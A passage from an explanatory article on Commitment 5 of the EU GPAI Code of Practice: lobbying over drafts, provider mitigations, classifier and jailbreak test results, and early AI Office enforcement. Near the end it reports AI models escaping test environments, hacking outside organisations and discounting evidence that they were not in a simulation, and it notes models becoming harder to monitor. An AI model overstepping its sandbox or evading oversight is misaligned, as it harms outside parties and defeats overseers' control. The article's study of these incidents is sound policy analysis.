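Industry complained mainly that the third draft was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act. The most detailed statement of these complaints is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which has no named author. It probably came from Microsoft, because the German parliament's lobby register lists it on a page whose timestamp matches one in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), the entry for Microsoft's German subsidiary.

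The statement argued that overlapping and inflexible rules would use up limited risk-management resources without improving safety. It recommended merging the commitments on lifecycle assessment, risk analysis, safety mitigations and security mitigations. It also recommended making outside assessment optional, and removing harmful manipulation from the list of mandatory risks because that risk depends heavily on the product built around a model.

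Other industry groups made similar points. Twelve digital associations called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and objected to its reporting burden, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* warned that regulatory overreach could put signatories at a disadvantage. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued instead in *EU AI Act* that small and open developers could not meet the systemic-risk requirements as well-resourced companies could. It also doubted the chairs' assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under those requirements.

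Civil society groups were more concerned about which risks the Code covered. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, criticised the third draft in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) for making privacy risks optional and leaving out environmental ones. The Center for AI and Digital Policy complained that the draft weakened transparency and that its requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

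These objections matter for Commitment 5, even though they barely concern its wording. Signatories have to mitigate only the systemic risks they have identified, so a risk they aren't required to look for may go unmitigated, however strict the standard is.

Several changes in the final text match industry's requests. The number of safety and security commitments fell from 16 to 10, and the three measures on safety mitigations became one. Dropping "state-of-the-art" also brought the text closer to Article 55, which attaches no such standard to mitigation. However, the statement that probably came from Microsoft contains no request to delete that term or "further reduce". Its only suggestion about Commitment II.6 was to merge it with others, but the drafters kept safety and security mitigations separate. They also kept harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories must assess, and a signatory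 that uses no outside evaluator must still justify this.

Civil society groups got less of what they wanted. The final text did not add privacy or environmental harm to the four named systemic risks. It does require signatories to look for other systemic risks and describe in the Model Report how they did so, but the third draft already contained a similar reporting duty.

None of this proves that lobbying caused any particular change. The chairs wrote that the chapter incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and that drafting it required "difficult trade-offs" and work within legal constraints. They did not attribute individual edits to anyone.

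On the day the Code was published, the German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) described it as simpler than the first drafts and closer to the law, but still considered its assessment duties too vague and its bureaucracy too heavy. In a separate statement, the association welcomed the focus on safety results over prescribed methods.

### Reviewing the chapter

In the statement they published with the July 2025 Safety and Security chapter of the GPAI Code of Practice, the chairs urged the Commission to set up regular reviews of the text, for example every two years, so that providers would know when to expect changes. Independent experts and other stakeholders would contribute, but a review could be less thorough than the original nine-month drafting process. The chairs also wanted a procedure for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional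 cases", and continuing guidance from the AI Office between updates.

A revision would not automatically bind existing signatories. The third draft's preamble recognised that they would need to sign any update.

The first review would be due in July 2027 on a two-year cycle. The copy of the chapter on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, still had the original wording of Commitment 5 in August 2026. The AI Office may have begun preparing a review, but it has not announced a revised text.

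## How do providers carry it out, and do the mitigations work?

Signatories mostly carry out Commitment 5 by training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, and limiting who can use their most capable models. Published tests provide fairly good evidence that filters work against questions about biological and chemical weapons. There is much less evidence that mitigations work for AI agents and loss of control, the topics the Commission has asked about most pointedly since its enforcement powers began.

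### What signatories say they do

At the end of July 2026, days before those powers began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). That account gives the company's own interpretation of its duties. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, the public safety report on one of OpenAI's 2026 models, is a better guide to practice. Martino Lena highlights two decisions in it.

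Safety mitigations can make a model's capabilities harder to test. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refuses during a capability test, testers can't tell whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted such refusals as completed tasks, preferring to overestimate the danger. This cautious approach suits the Code's requirement to compare a model with and without its mitigations.

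The other decision, to release Astra, is harder to defend. OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. It treated Astra's alignment, meaning its trained tendency to behave as intended, as the main safeguard. The Code lists transparent reasoning as an example of an emerging mitigation. As that transparency weakened, OpenAI came to rely more on alignment, which outsiders can hardly check.

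AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (July 2025) pointed out that Anthropic's written policy at the time lacked comprehensive risk management for cyber offence and did not address manipulation. The Code requires signatories to assess both risks. Cyber offence has since become the main reason Anthropic gives for restricting its strongest models.

For open-weight models, the best-documented case also comes from OpenAI. Around the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a determined downloader could achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that this version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both areas. Whether or not gpt-oss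 counts as a model with systemic risk, Measure 5.1 calls for this kind of test, because it does not assume that a model will keep refusing harmful requests once people can download and modify it. The paper also argues that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could already do. That argument is weaker, because successive releases could each add little risk but together add a lot.

### How specific the promises are

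In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. None of the twelve is based in the EU, so the results don't cover Mistral AI, the best-known European signatory. The "peer ceiling" in the table below is the score a company would get if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion.

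| Dimension | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment (mitigation) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies tend to promise to develop mitigations instead of specifying them in advance. For loss of control, they typically describe open research directions. Many use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development. Some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

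The scores have limitations. SaferAI measured companies against a standard that its own staff had helped write, and its "risk treatment" score includes protection against theft, which belongs to Commitment 6. The researchers also scored what companies had written, not how well it worked, and a company may do more than it promises. The Frameworks that signatories give the AI Office may be more specific than the public ones.

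*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford review that uses the numbering of an earlier draft, appears more favourable. It found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures. The two results are compatible because most companies have written something about most measures, but seldom anything precise enough for an outsider to hold them to.

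### Anthropic's staged releases

Anthropic's 2026 releases are the clearest case of staged access. In April, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI (2026) concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

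In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By November it was offering one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

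The two months between April and June gave defenders a head start. How much harm this prevented is unknown, because there is no comparison case in which Anthropic released the model to everyone at once. In the later arrangement, staging also depends heavily on other mitigations. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only the safeguards keep ordinary users from getting Mythos-level help. With approved Mythos users, Anthropic has to rely more on vetting and monitoring.

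GovAI found that trusted access programmes are evaluated less consistently than standard releases. This matters because an approved user may be malicious, or someone may steal the account, and tests of the public version show little about how much help that person would get. GovAI's report puts the evaluation of trusted access first among its five priorities, which also include reporting how well safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse. Evaluation methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much between companies that the AI Office would struggle to compare them.

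Outside checks on the Mythos models have been uneven as well. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, but Martino Lena notes that the company did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Commitment 5 did not require any of these choices.

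### What the experiments show

**Filtering training data** has good experimental support as a protection for open-weight models, though only at small scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, after removing material relevant to biological threats from the training data for some of them. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, while safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering.

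However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering protects less when a model can search the web, as most agents can. The models were also far smaller than those Commitment 5 covers, and a much more capable model might work out some of the information removed from its training data.

For **input and output filters**, Anthropic has published detailed tests of its classifiers, the programs that do the filtering. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

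The researchers then tested a more usable version of the classifiers on 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. When Anthropic later opened a demonstration to the public, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

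In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic reported that a newer system used one-fortieth as much computing as a simpler design of the same kind and refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic, or one in 2,000. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

These results are strong, but they cover a narrow problem. Anthropic tested its own product, mostly on weapons questions that few people have a legitimate reason to ask. Cybersecurity is harder because the same request may come from a criminal or from someone repairing the software. A filter strict enough to stop criminals will often obstruct people doing repairs, which probably explains why Anthropic offers a separate version to approved organisations.

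The 86% figure comes from a test of a model that already had **refusal training**, the most common mitigation, and the model stopped only about one attempt in seven. Refusal training alone is therefore unlikely to be enough for a dangerous model under a standard that requires robustness against attack.

Several of the Code's other examples have little evidence behind them, and **quantitative safety guarantees** have the least. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) says such a guarantee would need a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a way to prove that the AI system meets it. This is a research programme, and no signatory is known to have produced such a guarantee for a leading general-purpose model. AI has become very good at writing proofs, which may help with the proof itself. It helps less with the world model and the definition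 of safety, since nobody has a precise description of, for example, every way to assist a bioterrorist.

Tools for other actors and safe ecosystems of agents are also largely untested as ways to reduce systemic risk, and one provider's experiment could provide only limited evidence.

### Agents

In most of these tests, someone asks a model for something harmful. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that filters and refusals work best against such requests and much less well when harm builds up over a long series of actions. In its example, someone who hijacks an agent that gives financial or health advice could have it steer a user's choices a little at a time, with no single message that a filter would catch. Misalignment can be just as gradual, when an agent slowly adopts harmful strategies while pursuing a legitimate goal.

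Staged access is "somewhat more promising", according to the article, because it can keep the most capable agents away from malicious users. But once users have access, staging gives the provider no control over how they build the model into agents or what those agents do.

This is a strong objection to the current methods, but a weaker one to Commitment 5 itself. Under the commitment, a provider whose filters cannot handle agents has to find something better or limit what it releases. But nobody has yet shown what would be sufficient, which leaves much to each provider's judgment.

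### The dispute over discretion

Critics object that providers largely define for themselves what counts as safe. Martino Lena argues that companies present value judgments as technical ones. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where such judgments arise, so that every provider would have to state its choice and the reasons for it, but she does not want regulators to dictate the choice.

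In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

Defenders of the Code reply that a fixed list of mitigations would date quickly, which is why the drafters declined to impose one. The experiments support them, because a rule based on the classifiers of early 2025 would have tied providers to a less efficient design within a year. AI Frontiers similarly argues that fixed thresholds remain hard to define for all risks while AI risk management is so new. But it calls on regulators to work towards explicit limits like those in aviation, where the US standard allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight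 hours.

The other main defence is that the AI Office sees the reasoning even if the public does not. That helps only if the Office can assess it. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began. They have to examine several of the world's best-funded companies, whose models change every few months.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about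 Article 55.

By then, the AI Office had two specific incidents to ask about. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 1 August, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

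Anthropic later counted four such incidents. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Refusal training and filters on users' requests did little because the testers wanted the models to hack. The containment around the models and the models' own restraint both failed, and these are the safeguards for which the published experiments provide the least evidence.

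Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission says it also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control and how well people can monitor models.

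Uuk reports that a Commission spokesperson later said the questions concerned how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

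So far, this record supports the critics somewhat more than the defenders. The AI Office noticed that the documents were inadequate and had the power to demand more. But it still has to ask how many incidents occurred, so it does not yet have a full view of the facts, let alone the providers' reasoning. It also has not publicly ruled on whether any provider's mitigations are appropriate or its accepted risks acceptable, so the discretion at the centre of the dispute is still untested.

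### Does the Act cover research testing?

The investigations could fail regardless of the quality of the safeguards, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same question about models that escape a test environment.

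People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55's reference to development and Commitment 5's reference to the "entire model lifecycle" give this reading some support.

However, the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the AI Act, so it cannot settle whether the exclusion applies. If the exclusion does apply, a signatory that neglected its mitigations during testing would breach Commitment 5 but not the Act.

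Article 2(8) makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. That definition hardly fits a model that escapes by accident and breaks into real companies.

The Commission's better argument depends on timing. The exclusion covers only tests done before a model reaches the market, so later tests would not be exempt. If a company released a model after such an incident, the Commission could also ask whether the company's risk assessment and mitigations at release took account of what the test had revealed, because Article 55 clearly applies to models on the market.
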